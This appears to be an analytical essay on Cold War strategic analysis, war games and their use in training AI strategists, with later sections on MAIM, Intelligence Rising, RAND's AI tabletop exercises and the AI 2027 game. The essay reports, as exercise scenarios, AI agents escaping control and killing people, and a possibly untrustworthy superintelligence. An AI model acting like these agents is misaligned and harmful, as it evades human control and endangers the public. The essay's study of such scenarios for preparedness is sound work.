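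The team then calculated how much each system would cost if it had to destroy the same set of Soviet industrial targets after a Soviet first strike. The table gives the results for three sizes of Soviet attack on the bomber force. The first figure in each cell is the three-year cost in billions of dollars, and the second is the number of extra B-47s needed to replace those destroyed on the ground.

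| Soviet bombs used against the bombers | Air refueling | Ground refueling | Advanced overseas bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40.1; 22 | 22.4; 40 | 32.5; 580 |
| 120 | 45.9; 256 | 26.4; 395 | 47.1; 1,500 |
| 240 | 63.7; 977 | 34.3; 913 | 64.4; 3,020 |

Ground refueling was cheapest at every level of attack. Advanced overseas bases were clearly cheaper than air refueling against 30 bombs, but lost that advantage against 120. The largest attack is somewhat harsher on the overseas bases than the number of bombs suggests, because for that attack the team assumed that the Soviets would strike those bases twice for each American strike. Intermediate bases did worst, because their bombers needed costly refueling to reach the targets and were still too exposed to escape an attack.

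Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended keeping the fuel overseas and the bombers at home. A bomber would spend only two or three hours on a refueling base near Soviet territory, and at irregular times, so the base would probably be empty when attacked. At home, the bombers would depend on evacuation. The team wanted evacuation to start automatically when radar showed enough unidentified aircraft, with the threshold set low enough that crews would practice two or three times a year. They also suggested stocking the parts most likely to suffer blast damage, such as control surfaces. These cost little, but without them a damaged bomber might stand idle for weeks or months.

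Popular accounts tend to omit the overseas half of this recommendation. Prasad and Schneider write that Wohlstetter wanted the bombers in the United States and dispersed over several locations. The 1954 report treats dispersal as a poor substitute for evacuation, because the Soviets could add a bomb for each additional base. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter had to assure a General Smith that he considered overseas bases indispensable.

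### Why the answer held up

The team avoided Paxson's mistake partly by choosing a better measure, the cost of each bomber that survived to fight. One option they examined was to strengthen the overseas bases with more radar, interceptors and blast protection. This raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30 percent but lowered the cost of each surviving bomber by 35 percent, so the share that survived must have doubled. An analyst who looked only at the cost per bomber bought would have rejected the improvements.

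They also gave the losing systems several advantages. They ignored some indirect effects of bombing the overseas bases, such as the loss of fuel and repair facilities, and assumed that half of the strikes from those bases would be less exposed than the plan implied. They ignored bomber losses from several air refuelings in a row going wrong. RAND's analysts called this an a fortiori comparison. If an option wins even when the assumptions favor its rivals, correcting the assumptions will only widen its lead. This was one of the most useful techniques a trainee could have learned from the study, because it lets an analyst reach a firm conclusion from very uncertain numbers.

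The team stated the study's limits. Most of the calculations covered one set of industrial targets and only the bombers already planned. Nobody reliably knew what the Soviets would be able to do in 1956. An intercontinental missile would arrive with almost no warning, so evacuation would no longer be enough in the 1960s. Like much of RAND's work, the study also left out some physical effects of nuclear weapons, notably fire.

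Wohlstetter and his colleagues presented the Air Force as already moving in their direction, noting that recent plans had adopted refueling bases for some medium-bomber wings. But Prasad and Schneider write that General LeMay, who by then commanded the bombers, opposed the plan because basing them at home would cost him some of his authority. He proposed several alternatives, and Wohlstetter went around him to the secretary of defense and General Nathan Twining. The two accounts can both be true. Planners in Washington could have adopted part of the idea while LeMay fought the rest, and Wohlstetter and his colleagues, who were writing for the Air Force, had good reason not to publicize a quarrel with one of its commanders.

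### A version small enough to do by hand

The Air Force had a serious argument for overseas bases because bombers close to their targets can attack more often. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, considered a force that could mount more than two and a half times as many strikes from overseas as from the United States in the same period. We can test this argument with simplified figures.

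Suppose the budget is $12 billion. A bomber that operates from home and refuels overseas costs $12 million, so the budget buys 1,000. A bomber that operates from overseas costs $15 million because of the extra supplies and defenses, so the budget buys 800. In the time a home bomber flies one mission, an overseas bomber flies 2.5.

| Situation | Missions from home bases | Missions from overseas bases |
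|---|---|---|
| No Soviet attack | 1,000 | 800 × 2.5 = 2,000 |
| Surprise attack; home bases have warning | 1,000 × 0.8 = 800 | 800 × 0.2 × 2.5 = 400 |
| Surprise attack; nobody has warning | 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 | 800 × 0.2 × 2.5 = 400 |

Without an attack, the overseas force flies twice as many missions as the home force. If a surprise attack destroys 80 percent of the overseas bombers but only 20 percent of those at home, the home force flies twice as many. The overseas force keeps its lead only if it loses less than 60 percent of its bombers, since 800 × 0.4 × 2.5 equals the home force's 800 missions. Whether overseas losses would exceed 60 percent therefore matters much more than a 10 percent error in the price of a bomber.

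The last row shows why radar and evacuation were a necessary part of the recommendation. If the home bases get no warning, moving the bombers home gains nothing. (The example is generous to the overseas force here, because in the Air Force's plan those bombers also started the war on American bases.)

Refueling bases cost so much less than operating bases that ground refueling beat the overseas system even against a weak attack. Even when the team assumed that overseas bombers could fly twice as often, the home force destroyed targets faster for the same money, because the overseas force had to spend so much on supplies, defenses and replacements for bombers destroyed on the ground.

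### What game theory added

The basing study treated the Soviets as an opponent who would examine each American system and attack its weakest point. Game theory makes that idea precise. According to American Heritage, John von Neumann arrived at it in 1928 through a poker game.

Suppose the bombers can refuel at any of ten bases and the Soviets can bomb only one. If the bombers always use the same base, the Soviets will learn which it is and destroy them. If they choose a base at random each time, the Soviets will find them one time in ten, whichever base they bomb. No fixed pattern does better, because the Soviets could learn it. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game with two players, a finite list of options and one side's gain equal to the other's loss has a solution like this. Each player has a strategy, sometimes a random one, that guarantees him a certain average result whatever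 his opponent does. Wohlstetter's team recommended feints, dummy bombers and random schedules for the refueling bases on much the same reasoning, though they didn't solve a formal game.

Nuclear war isn't that kind of game, because both sides can lose. The usual introduction to games with a shared interest is the prisoner's dilemma. Police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both keep quiet, each gets one year. If one talks and the other doesn't, the talker goes free and the other gets ten years. If both talk, each gets five. Each is better off talking whatever the other does, because he goes free instead of serving one year, or serves five years instead of ten. So both talk, and both serve five years when they could have served one. Fred Kaplan's explanation in American Heritage stresses the prisoners' uncertainty about each other, but each would still do better by talking even if he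 knew exactly what the other would do. An arms race can have the same structure, which is one reason to want agreements that both sides can check.

Game theory worked less well with more than two players. Suppose three people must divide $100 by majority vote. Two of them agree to take $50 each. The third, who would get nothing, offers one of the two $60 and keeps $40. The person now left out can make a better offer to someone else, and so on. Any division leaves some pair who could both do better by breaking it, so the rules of the game don't determine the result. It depends on alliances, threats, habit and trust, which are hard to put into a table of payoffs.

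The theory also assumes that the players' options and preferences are known. Wohlstetter's team could list the ways the Soviets might attack an airfield, and they tested a wide range of Soviet forces. Nobody could list Soviet motives that way, so Brodie and Wohlstetter could go on disagreeing about them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known attempt to apply nuclear strategy to AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), whose name echoes mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a state which seemed close to dominating the others through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, which they could do with spies, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centers.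 Because every major power knows this, none should dare to bid openly for dominance. They held that the leading AI powers are already in this situation, and they wanted to make it more stable, for instance by building data centers away from cities.

MAIM is less like mutual assured destruction than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, and it is most stable when each side's weapons are safe, as submarines are when the enemy can't find them. MAIM rests on attacking before a rival succeeds, and it works only while each side's data centers can be found and attacked. In this respect it is closer to bombing another country's nuclear reactor than to mutual assured destruction. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the parallel soon after the paper appeared. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,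 a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extreme danger, examined what would have to change before MAIM met the usual conditions for deterrence, such as clear red lines.

An analyst using the basing study's method would assess each step of stopping a rival's project separately. A state must notice the project in time, decide to act, get through the defenses, and do damage that the rival can't quickly repair. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. A defender of MAIM can answer that a state may try more than once, and three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 79 percent of the time. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because after the first one the rival will look for spies and move equipment.

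How reliable sabotage must be to deter a state from racing depends on what that state expects to gain. A state that compares its expected gains and losses will race if its chance of success times the value of the prize exceeds its chance of being stopped times the loss. If sabotage works 41 percent of the time, racing is worthwhile whenever the prize is worth more than about 0.7 times the loss. If it works 79 percent of the time, the prize must be worth almost four times the loss. Leaders who believe that superintelligent AI would bring lasting dominance might well value it at more than that. The belief that makes other states willing to sabotage a project therefore also makes its owner willing to take the risk.

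Game theory's two limits apply here too. If the United States and China each disable the other's most advanced project, a company or a third country may take the lead, so each has to deter many developers at once. The options are also less clear than they were for bombers, because a developer might spread training over many sites or use better algorithms that need less hardware. These problems don't prove that MAIM is wrong. Hendrycks has defended deterrence as better than the alternatives, and large AI projects still depend on data centers that are hard to hide. But strategists can take only their questions from the nuclear analogy, and have to estimate the probabilities from evidence about AI.

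### What AI strategy trainees learn

People who want to become AI risk strategists usually start with a short course or fellowship. BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit, offers *AGI Strategy*, a course of about 25 hours taken either in one intensive week or part-time over five. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Participants read about what drives AI progress, what might go wrong and what might prevent it, discuss the readings in small facilitated groups, and plan their next steps.

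Fellowships are closer to RAND's apprenticeship. The Centre for the Governance of AI runs three-month fellowships in which fellows research a question with a supervisor, attend seminars and normally produce a paper or policy report. MATS pairs fellows with mentors for ten to twelve weeks, and some fellows stay longer. It is mainly for technical AI safety researchers but also accepts people working on governance. Some other programs add role-play exercises.

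AI fellowships differ from RAND mainly in how much time they allow. Wohlstetter's team worked on one question for about two years before finishing the first phase, and then kept returning to it. A three-month fellow can write a good paper, but has little chance to have a skeptical official reject it, then revise it and try again. The fellow also usually works alone with one supervisor, while Wohlstetter could call on engineers, economists and mathematicians in the same building. But AI fellows can publish their work, so critics outside their institute can find the mistakes.

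There is little evidence on how well this kind of training works. In 2024 MATS reported on a survey of people from its first four programs. Of the 46 percent who replied, 78 percent were working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. That is a good result for a program meant to fill jobs, although people who stayed in the field were probably more likely to reply, and many of them might have entered it anyway. The survey is also weak evidence on whether the training made them better analysts. None of the three organizations seems to have compared its fellows' later work with that of applicants it narrowly rejected. RAND never made such a comparison either, so the case for its apprenticeship rests on studies like Wohlstetter's, but RAND also produced Paxson's.

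## War games and crisis exercises as training

RAND's analysts could calculate what a surprise attack would do to a bomber force, but calculating gave them no practice in deciding what to do about one. Some of them turned to war games for that practice. In a war game, people play the parties to a conflict and make decisions under set rules. Armies had trained officers this way for more than a century. In the mid-1950s, two RAND departments added diplomacy and domestic politics to the fighting, and each called its version the Cold War Game.

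### Two versions of one game

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery 2021, *Texas National Security Review*) reconstructs both games from RAND's archives. In the mathematicians' game, which came first, players jointly ran 19 countries for two weeks. They traded five commodities, made alliances, sabotaged rivals and fought with conventional or atomic weapons, and they could all see each other's boards. Olaf Helmer hoped such a game would predict the consequences of real strategies. He wanted experts to use their judgement only in writing the rules, and he compared the player to "something like an analogue computer". In one early game the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who ran an invented Middle East, then occupied them both. The final round reached atomic war after about two simulated years.

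RAND's social scientists thought this ridiculous. Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and two colleagues designed a game with no list of permitted moves, in which specialists played the leaders of the countries they studied. A player wrote down a move, dated it and handed it to a referee, sometimes with his reasons and what he expected to happen. The referee could reject any move the real government would not be free to make, though the player could argue. Moves were secret unless the referee chose to leak them, accurately or not. Another group played "Nature" and introduced events that no government controls, such as famines, riots, inventions and the deaths of leaders. The referee could also go back to an earlier move and have everyone play on from a different decision.

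The Soviet and European teams had to do what they thought their governments would do, while the American team could try any strategy, without regard to voters or current policy.

They played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two rounds took days. A dozen staff spent about half their time on the third for four weeks. For the fourth, the State Department lent three senior diplomats, and 13 people worked on the game almost full-time for a month. One of the diplomats, Edward Page, played the Soviet Union with two RAND scholars, while Nathan Leites helped play Western Europe and Herman Kahn advised on technical questions.

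No round reached nuclear war. The Soviet team found that a peaceful foreign policy divided NATO, because the Europeans became reluctant to pay for weapons. The French team's unstable government exasperated the Americans, as the real French government did. These quarrels led to an analysis of when the United States might offer to share nuclear weapons with its allies. The designers considered it one of the game's most useful products.

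Goldhamer had written beforehand that the game was meant to raise questions for discussion, and that it would not test strategies quickly or effectively. Goldhamer and Speier claimed more in *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), listing three benefits: education, finding problems for research, and testing a strategy before real events did. Education had the best support, because players said they had gained insight into the pressure and uncertainty officials face when making decisions. The RAND mathematician Robert Specht had already identified a problem with using games for prediction: realistic games are too complicated to repeat, and simplifying them enough to repeat makes them unrealistic.

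### Moral judgement without moral arguments

RAND's analysts rarely discussed the morality of nuclear war, and Emery found no explicit moral argument in the surviving records of either game. He argues that moral judgement entered the social scientists' game anyway, because its realism made players feel responsible for what they did. His strongest evidence comes from W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, who wrote in 1958 that players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility" and sometimes found the game exhausting. People who had demanded bold policies in print became cautious once they had to choose, and afterwards they judged real foreign policy differently. When Davison ran a version at MIT, a graduate student who was a staunch Democrat expressed new sympathy for John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state.

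Emery's comparison is suggestive, but the two games differed in more than realism. The social scientists' referee could reject a move that was out of character, so he could have blocked a sudden nuclear attack. The mathematicians' rules also seem to have rewarded striking first. In a table from 1955, a hydrogen bomb attack destroyed 50 percent of the target's capital and 30 percent of its population if neither side had recently been hit. If the attacker had already been hit that year, the losses fell to 30 and 15 percent, though a heavier attack did the same damage either way. Even a player without emotions could therefore see a reason to attack early. Emery argues that self-interest alone should have produced restraint in both games, but that holds only if the rules made war equally disastrous in both.

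Reid Pauly, a political scientist, later studied 26 games from 1958 to 1972 that descended from the social scientists' version. Players used nuclear weapons in only two. They mostly cited deterrence, practicality and reputation as reasons for their restraint, and rarely the immorality of the weapons. Emery takes this as a sign that they kept their moral doubts private, though people with few such doubts would have given the same reasons. There is better evidence that the games affected players emotionally. Of 77 participants in the MIT games who answered a question about their emotional involvement, 50 called it "extreme" or "intense".

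### Schelling's crisis games

The State Department began considering the method for training diplomats in 1958, and Lincoln Bloomfield, a former department official, adopted the RAND model at MIT. People now call these exercises free-form games. *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985), a RAND guide to their uses and limits, treats them as an organized way of examining certain problems.

In September 1961, with the Soviet Union threatening Western access to Berlin, Schelling ran crisis games at Camp David for officials from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. Those involved remembered how hard it was to start a fight, because the players kept finding ways to avoid war however often the organizers provoked them. The social scientists' game had a similar result. Officials may be just as reluctant to fight in a real crisis, or they may be careful in front of colleagues whose opinion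 matters to their careers.

Schelling argued for games on the grounds that no analyst, however rigorous, can list the things that would never occur to him, and an opponent played by somebody else will do some of those things. RAND credits a game it ran in 1961 with the idea of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which would be an example. This is probably too generous, because Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, had publicly campaigned for a direct line in 1960, and the two governments set it up only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The game may still have persuaded officials whom Gorkin's campaign had not.

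Players could also learn something and not act on it. In 1964 the Pentagon ran games, code-named Sigma, on a proposed bombing campaign against North Vietnam. In the games, bombing failed to make the North give way, and the United States was drawn deeper into the war. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, was among the senior officials who took part, yet the United States began the bombing campaign early the next year.

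### Why a skeptic would discount the results

The officials who disregarded Sigma had one reasonable excuse, which is that whoever writes a scenario and judges the moves partly decides how the game ends. The RAND social scientist Paul Kecskemeti had a good answer to this objection. He argued that quantified social science also depends on somebody's judgement, but that the judgement is made earlier and is harder to see. In a free-form game, the players at least hear the referee's ruling and can dispute it. This supports using games to examine assumptions, but a game's result still isn't independent evidence for an assumption its designers built in.

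Players also differ from the leaders they portray. The Americans who played the Soviet government in 1956 knew a great deal about it, but they could still give it American reactions, a mistake called mirror-imaging. Pauly found that elite players, such as diplomats, officers and strategists, were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than other players, so the choice of players affects the outcome. This objection is weaker against training than against prediction, because officials can train in their own roles and needn't resemble Khrushchev. But whoever plays the adversary must be convincing, or the officials will learn to handle the wrong kind of opponent.

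Designers can replay a game with one thing changed. Niblack and Kanter built a RAND game for this purpose, with a system for recording play and variables they could reset (*Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, 1990). The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* extends the case for such experimental games to the effect of AI on nuclear decisions. These experiments need many players, though, because people who discuss a crisis in one room influence one another, so ten games with twelve players each give something closer to ten observations than 120.

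### Intelligence Rising

The AI exercise with the longest published record is Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began developing in 2017. There are usually four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among AI projects, without knowing what the others are doing. It can keep some moves secret. A facilitator resolves everything at once, using dice and each team's stock of money, soft power, military power and cyber power. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a full game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, told Axios that attempts at a much shorter version had failed.

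In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies usually outran the governments trying to regulate them. The side losing the race often attacked the leader near the end, commonly by hacking. The few agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were prone to defection. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most powerful AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team did.

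The companies' lead over governments came partly from the rules, because the designers set the game up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The teams' refusal to wait is more informative, because they were free to choose otherwise and many players already worried about AI safety. But the rules gave each team victory conditions, and a team gains little from waiting when the game is about to end. The designers also made AI progress faster than they expected, to shake players' confidence in slow progress, and then found that the real pace was closer to the game's than to their own forecasts.

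The sample of players was also skewed. All five conference games took place at Effective Altruism conferences, and in at least 25 of the 43 games most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Most players were also more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. They tended to portray China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, but this may reflect the players' own views more than China's actual behavior.

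The evidence that anyone learned from the game consists of the recollections of three facilitators, all of whom helped design it. They noticed that players arrived confident about how AI would develop and left less confident. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the games, and they left the players' own evaluations for a later publication. They also reported changes in their own views, including more worry that an AI race could cause a war and more willingness to accept a Chinese lead if Western countries kept their autonomy.

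### RAND's exercises on advanced AI

RAND's current exercises are much shorter. Ten to 16 people play the president's most senior national security advisers for two hours, with no preparation. They discuss a crisis, learn that it has changed, usually for the worse, and discuss it again. In *Robot Insurgency*, a cyberattack of unknown origin takes over vehicles, drones and water systems and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible.

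In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which the players wanted above all to know who had attacked. Many wanted to move forces toward the Taiwan Strait if it was China, but if it was a runaway AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks, and they could hardly do both. They therefore looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centers. They disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines.

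*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) was the first in this series of reports. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest set of runs on one scenario. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in the same format with three European governments.

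| Scenario | Runs and players | Crisis | What players most wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 runs | China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year; an American company claims to have it already | A reliable way to check such claims |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 runs, 50 players | A cyberattack turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents | Fast attribution and targeted shutdowns |
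| Viral Uplift | 10 runs, 119 players | A virus designed with AI escapes and causes a pandemic | Better biological surveillance |
| European exercises | 3 runs, 15 to 20 officials each | Criminals exploit an AI model that the government had funded | Agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis |

The European result is the most useful for training because it concerns something the players did. Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, they spent their time debating whether they faced one instead of responding. They also found it awkward to act against a company their own government had backed. Fewer of the American players were officials than the setting suggests. Of the 50 in *Robot Insurgency*, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and one of the four groups had no current or former senior official.

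RAND treats these exercises mainly as research into what the government should prepare. Girven, who works on them, says the aim is preparedness, not prediction, and counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, when the first report appeared. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of exercises in the hundreds. In the last Cold War Game, 13 people worked almost full time for a month, which comes to about 2,000 hours on a single exercise. The short format reaches many more people, but none of them spend weeks living with a decision, as Davison described.

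### The AI 2027 game and the evidence of learning

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a rapid advance to superhuman AI. The scenario drew partly on war games and then became the basis of a tabletop game. Treating the game's outcomes as support for the scenario therefore partly counts the same evidence twice.

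Each round lasts 30 minutes and represents a few months. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI and acknowledges that his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's would be. This is an extreme form of the old problem of Americans playing Soviets, since nobody has ever met a superintelligence. The game can still show human players how they treat an AI that is useful and perhaps untrustworthy. The format is also easy to adapt. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes running the game once as written and then rewriting it for people influential in the animal welfare movement, who played four rounds in three hours.

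Adler's title claims a lesson learned, which is the same kind of evidence as the student's new sympathy for Dulles. Both are honest reports by people who had just been through an absorbing experience, and neither shows that the player's later judgement improved. RAND's reports don't show this either, because they record what players wanted but don't test what they knew before and after. An observer can at least spot poor performance. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described a 2026 NATO-linked exercise on AI-enabled attacks in which ministries worked beside one another without coordinating. Running the exercise again with the same teams would show whether they had improved.

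Cybersecurity teachers have gone further. In *EduSOC* (2026), students investigated simulated security alerts for about 90 minutes and answered ten knowledge questions before and after, which gave 50 matched pairs of scores. This test can measure immediate gains in knowledge, but without a comparison group it can't separate the game's effect from the instructor's. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) describes an Australian student contest on social media manipulation, whose organizers surveyed 256 students beforehand but heard from only 83 afterwards. The students who liked the game were probably more likely to reply.

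Judgement in a crisis can be tested, though it is harder to test than knowledge of security alerts. The organisers of an AI exercise could give half the applicants the briefing papers and a discussion, and the other half the same papers and the game. Some months later, both groups could write advice on a new crisis, and experienced officials could grade it without knowing who had played.

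## Shared language, secrecy and the treatment of critics

Emery found no explicit moral argument in the surviving records of RAND's war games. About thirty years after those games, Carol Cohn, a college teacher opposed to nuclear weapons, spent a year among strategists and concluded that their vocabulary made moral arguments almost impossible to express. The strategists' vocabulary, secrecy and treatment of critics all encouraged insularity, the tendency of a professional group to recruit, cite, fund and believe its own members and to discount outsiders.

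### Cohn's year among the strategists

Cohn (1987), in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, describes how she came to spend a year among defense analysts. In the summer of 1984 she attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons, strategy and arms control for 48 college teachers, ten of them women. The organizers paid a large honorarium. Prominent strategists gave the lectures and kept mentioning what they had told Kennedy or heard from Kissinger. Afterwards the host university's center for defense technology and arms control, which she doesn't name, offered her a place. She spent the year attending lectures, talking with analysts, and interviewing graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

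At first Cohn mostly listened to the strategists. They called a weapon a "clean bomb" if it released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation, though it could still flatten a city, and they called dead civilians "collateral damage". They scoffed when President Reagan named the MX missile the "Peacekeeper", but they themselves called it a "damage limitation weapon" because it might destroy Soviet missiles on the ground. Cohn found the men charming, funny and decent, so she could not explain their language by saying that only callous people could talk like this.

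Then she learned to talk the same way, starting with the acronyms. A submarine-launched cruise missile was a "slick'em". She found this fun, and the more she talked about nuclear war, the less it frightened her. She thinks this was partly because she was concentrating on the puzzle of the words rather than on the war, and partly because of the point of view built into the language. She compares a description based on survivors' memories, in which black, faceless figures scream in the dust, with a general's remarks on keeping communications working in a "nuclear environment". The general's words suit someone who may have to fire the next weapon, but they cannot describe what the survivors saw.

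Once she could follow the discussions, she wanted to know why the United States needed bombers and land-based missiles when nobody could find its submarines, and why planners prepared for whatever the Soviets could do but made so little effort to judge what they intended. As an experiment, she asked in ordinary English, and the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to phrases like "escalation dominance", they gave her long, serious answers.

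But some of Cohn's questions had no equivalent in the new language. The closest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", a loose term that in practice meant a balance in the numbers and types of weapons, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist. In *Slick 'Ems, Glick 'Ems, Christmas Trees, and Cookie Cutters*, a shorter version of her account for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Cohn recalls how strategists avoided a challenge to an assumption: "Now you're talking about matters of theology."

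Cohn calls the last stage "the terror". She could discuss nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn. She would get excited about a new military argument for promising not to use nuclear weapons first, then notice she had forgotten the moral one. One analyst advised newcomers to learn the technical terms and "decide whether it's relevant later". Cohn's main conclusion is that this advice doesn't work, because a student who has learned the terms no longer judges relevance in the same way.

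### Counting missiles instead of people

Cohn's best evidence is a 1985 passage by the columnist Charles Krauthammer. He imagines that the United States and the Soviet Union each have 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece, and that destroying a missile in its silo takes about two warheads. An attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys 500 and has none left, while the victim still has 500. Krauthammer concludes that the aggressor ends up worse off than the victim. Cohn points out that about a thousand nuclear bombs have exploded in the victim's country and none in the aggressor's. Krauthammer's conclusion makes sense only if all that matters is how many weapons each side has left.

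A strategist could reasonably reply that planners count the surviving missiles because the threat of retaliation deters an attack. If each missile carried ten warheads, an attacker with 1,000 missiles could destroy 500 silos with only 100 of them and keep 900, and the count would reveal a real danger. The reasoning does include people, since they are what each side threatens. But the reply only helps someone who remembers why the missiles are being counted, and Krauthammer's phrasing shows how easily a writer can count them without mentioning the reason.

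Cohn claims that the language shapes how strategists think, but also that it is mostly a "gloss" on decisions that officials make for quite different reasons. If it is only a gloss, better language would change few weapons programs. Both claims can be true if the language determines who gets a hearing but has less effect on what the government buys. Cohn doesn't trace any particular decision, so her claim that the language is mostly a gloss remains a suspicion.

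### Is it the words or the company?

Musgrave, a political scientist who teaches Carol Cohn's article to students in Qatar, objects in *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran* that she has the order backwards. Musgrave thinks people first want to belong to a powerful group, and then adopt its way of talking. They could use other words, but they would lose their membership.

Cohn's story fits this account about as well as it fits her own, since she gave up plain English because the men patronized her. But this account doesn't easily explain why her fear faded, which she had neither wanted nor expected. The difference matters for course design. If the language causes the damage, teachers can assign survivors' testimony alongside the technical reading and have students restate every argument in plain English. If belonging causes it, those exercises will achieve little, and students will need careers that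 don't depend on the group's approval.

Musgrave also calls parts of the article speculative and rather Freudian, and notes that it describes only Americans. The Freudian label is partly fair. Cohn collected a lot of sexual imagery, including an officer's invitation to visitors to "pat the missile", but warned against inferring the men's motives from it. Elsewhere, though, she writes of men's desire to take over the power of giving birth. Her account of the questions she could no longer ask doesn't depend on the imagery or on this claim about men's desires.

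Cohn was one visitor at one center and already opposed nuclear weapons, so her account can't show how common her experience was. *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (Larkin, 2025) describes another case. Colleen Larkin read Cohn's article in 2016 as a second-year student at Wellesley, a women's college, and took it partly as a challenge to master the men's vocabulary better than they had. By the time she was a postdoctoral researcher on nuclear strategy, she sometimes caught herself getting annoyed with newcomers who recoiled from the jargon and went quiet. She now thinks recoiling is probably the normal response. She still finds the language useful and believes most people in the field want to reduce nuclear dangers, but she says that nobody enters the field without learning it and that it brings "a set of blinders". She adds that scholars of nuclear politics love to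 assign Cohn's article, while the leading journals publish little work in the same spirit.

Larkin's case isn't independent of Cohn's, because Larkin knew what to look for before she started. But the warning didn't protect her, so putting a reading on the syllabus is evidently not enough.

*The "Consensual Straitjacket"* (Hurlburt, Weingarten and colleagues, 2019), a study for the think tank New America, draws on interviews with 23 women who worked on American nuclear policy from the 1970s onward. The women distinguished sharply between two communities. They described arms control and nonproliferation as fairly open to new people and ideas, but said deterrence and targeting belonged to a small group of long-serving insiders, whom people in the field called priests, graybeards or silverbacks.

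Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, recalled that in deterrence work "you had to master the orthodoxy" and the technical details before having an opinion. Loren DeJonge Schulman, of the Center for a New American Security, said that newcomers needed 20 or 25 years of experience before they could raise a hand, and she found cybersecurity more open. A mentor told Elaine Bunn, later a senior Pentagon official for nuclear policy, that nobody would take her seriously if she worked only on arms control. Flournoy coined the phrase in the study's title. She meant that women tended to solve problems by re-examining basic assumptions. In remarks quoted by WestExec, a consulting firm, she said this was "not welcomed very much in the nuclear conversation".

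Women held 12 percent of the leadership positions in nuclear security between the 1970s and 2019, according to Ms.'s *What Four Decades of Women Working in Nuclear Policy Found*. Hurlburt and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews probably understate the pressure to conform, because people who couldn't or wouldn't meet the field's expectations had mostly left. But they interviewed no men, so we can't tell from their study which of the women's experiences were shared by every newcomer.

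Some of the pressure fell on men. Rofer, in *The Limiting Language of Nuclear Strategists*, retells a story from a 1993 chapter by Cohn. A physicist in a discussion of nuclear war realized that the group was talking about "only" 30 million deaths. When he said so, the others made him feel ashamed. In the same chapter, Cohn describes a war game in which her team refused to use its nuclear weapons and another player called her a wimp. Rofer, who spent 35 years as a chemist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argues that this fear of looking foolish also keeps writers and editors from publishing such criticism.

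### Whose arguments counted

Secrecy gave strategists a more formal way to tell insiders from outsiders. RAND had a guard in the lobby, doors that opened only to people with passes, and a top-secret section in its library. American Heritage traces the staff's sense of mission, and some of their self-importance, to this isolation.

A critic without a clearance could be wrong for reasons he had no way of discovering, as Blackett was about the hydrogen bomb. When an analyst told Cohn that the Air Force "doesn't target people, it targets shoe factories", she couldn't tell whether he meant it literally, because the target list is secret. She decided to trust him because he was careful and had seen the list for at least twenty years. Most outsiders had to judge such claims by the speaker's reputation.

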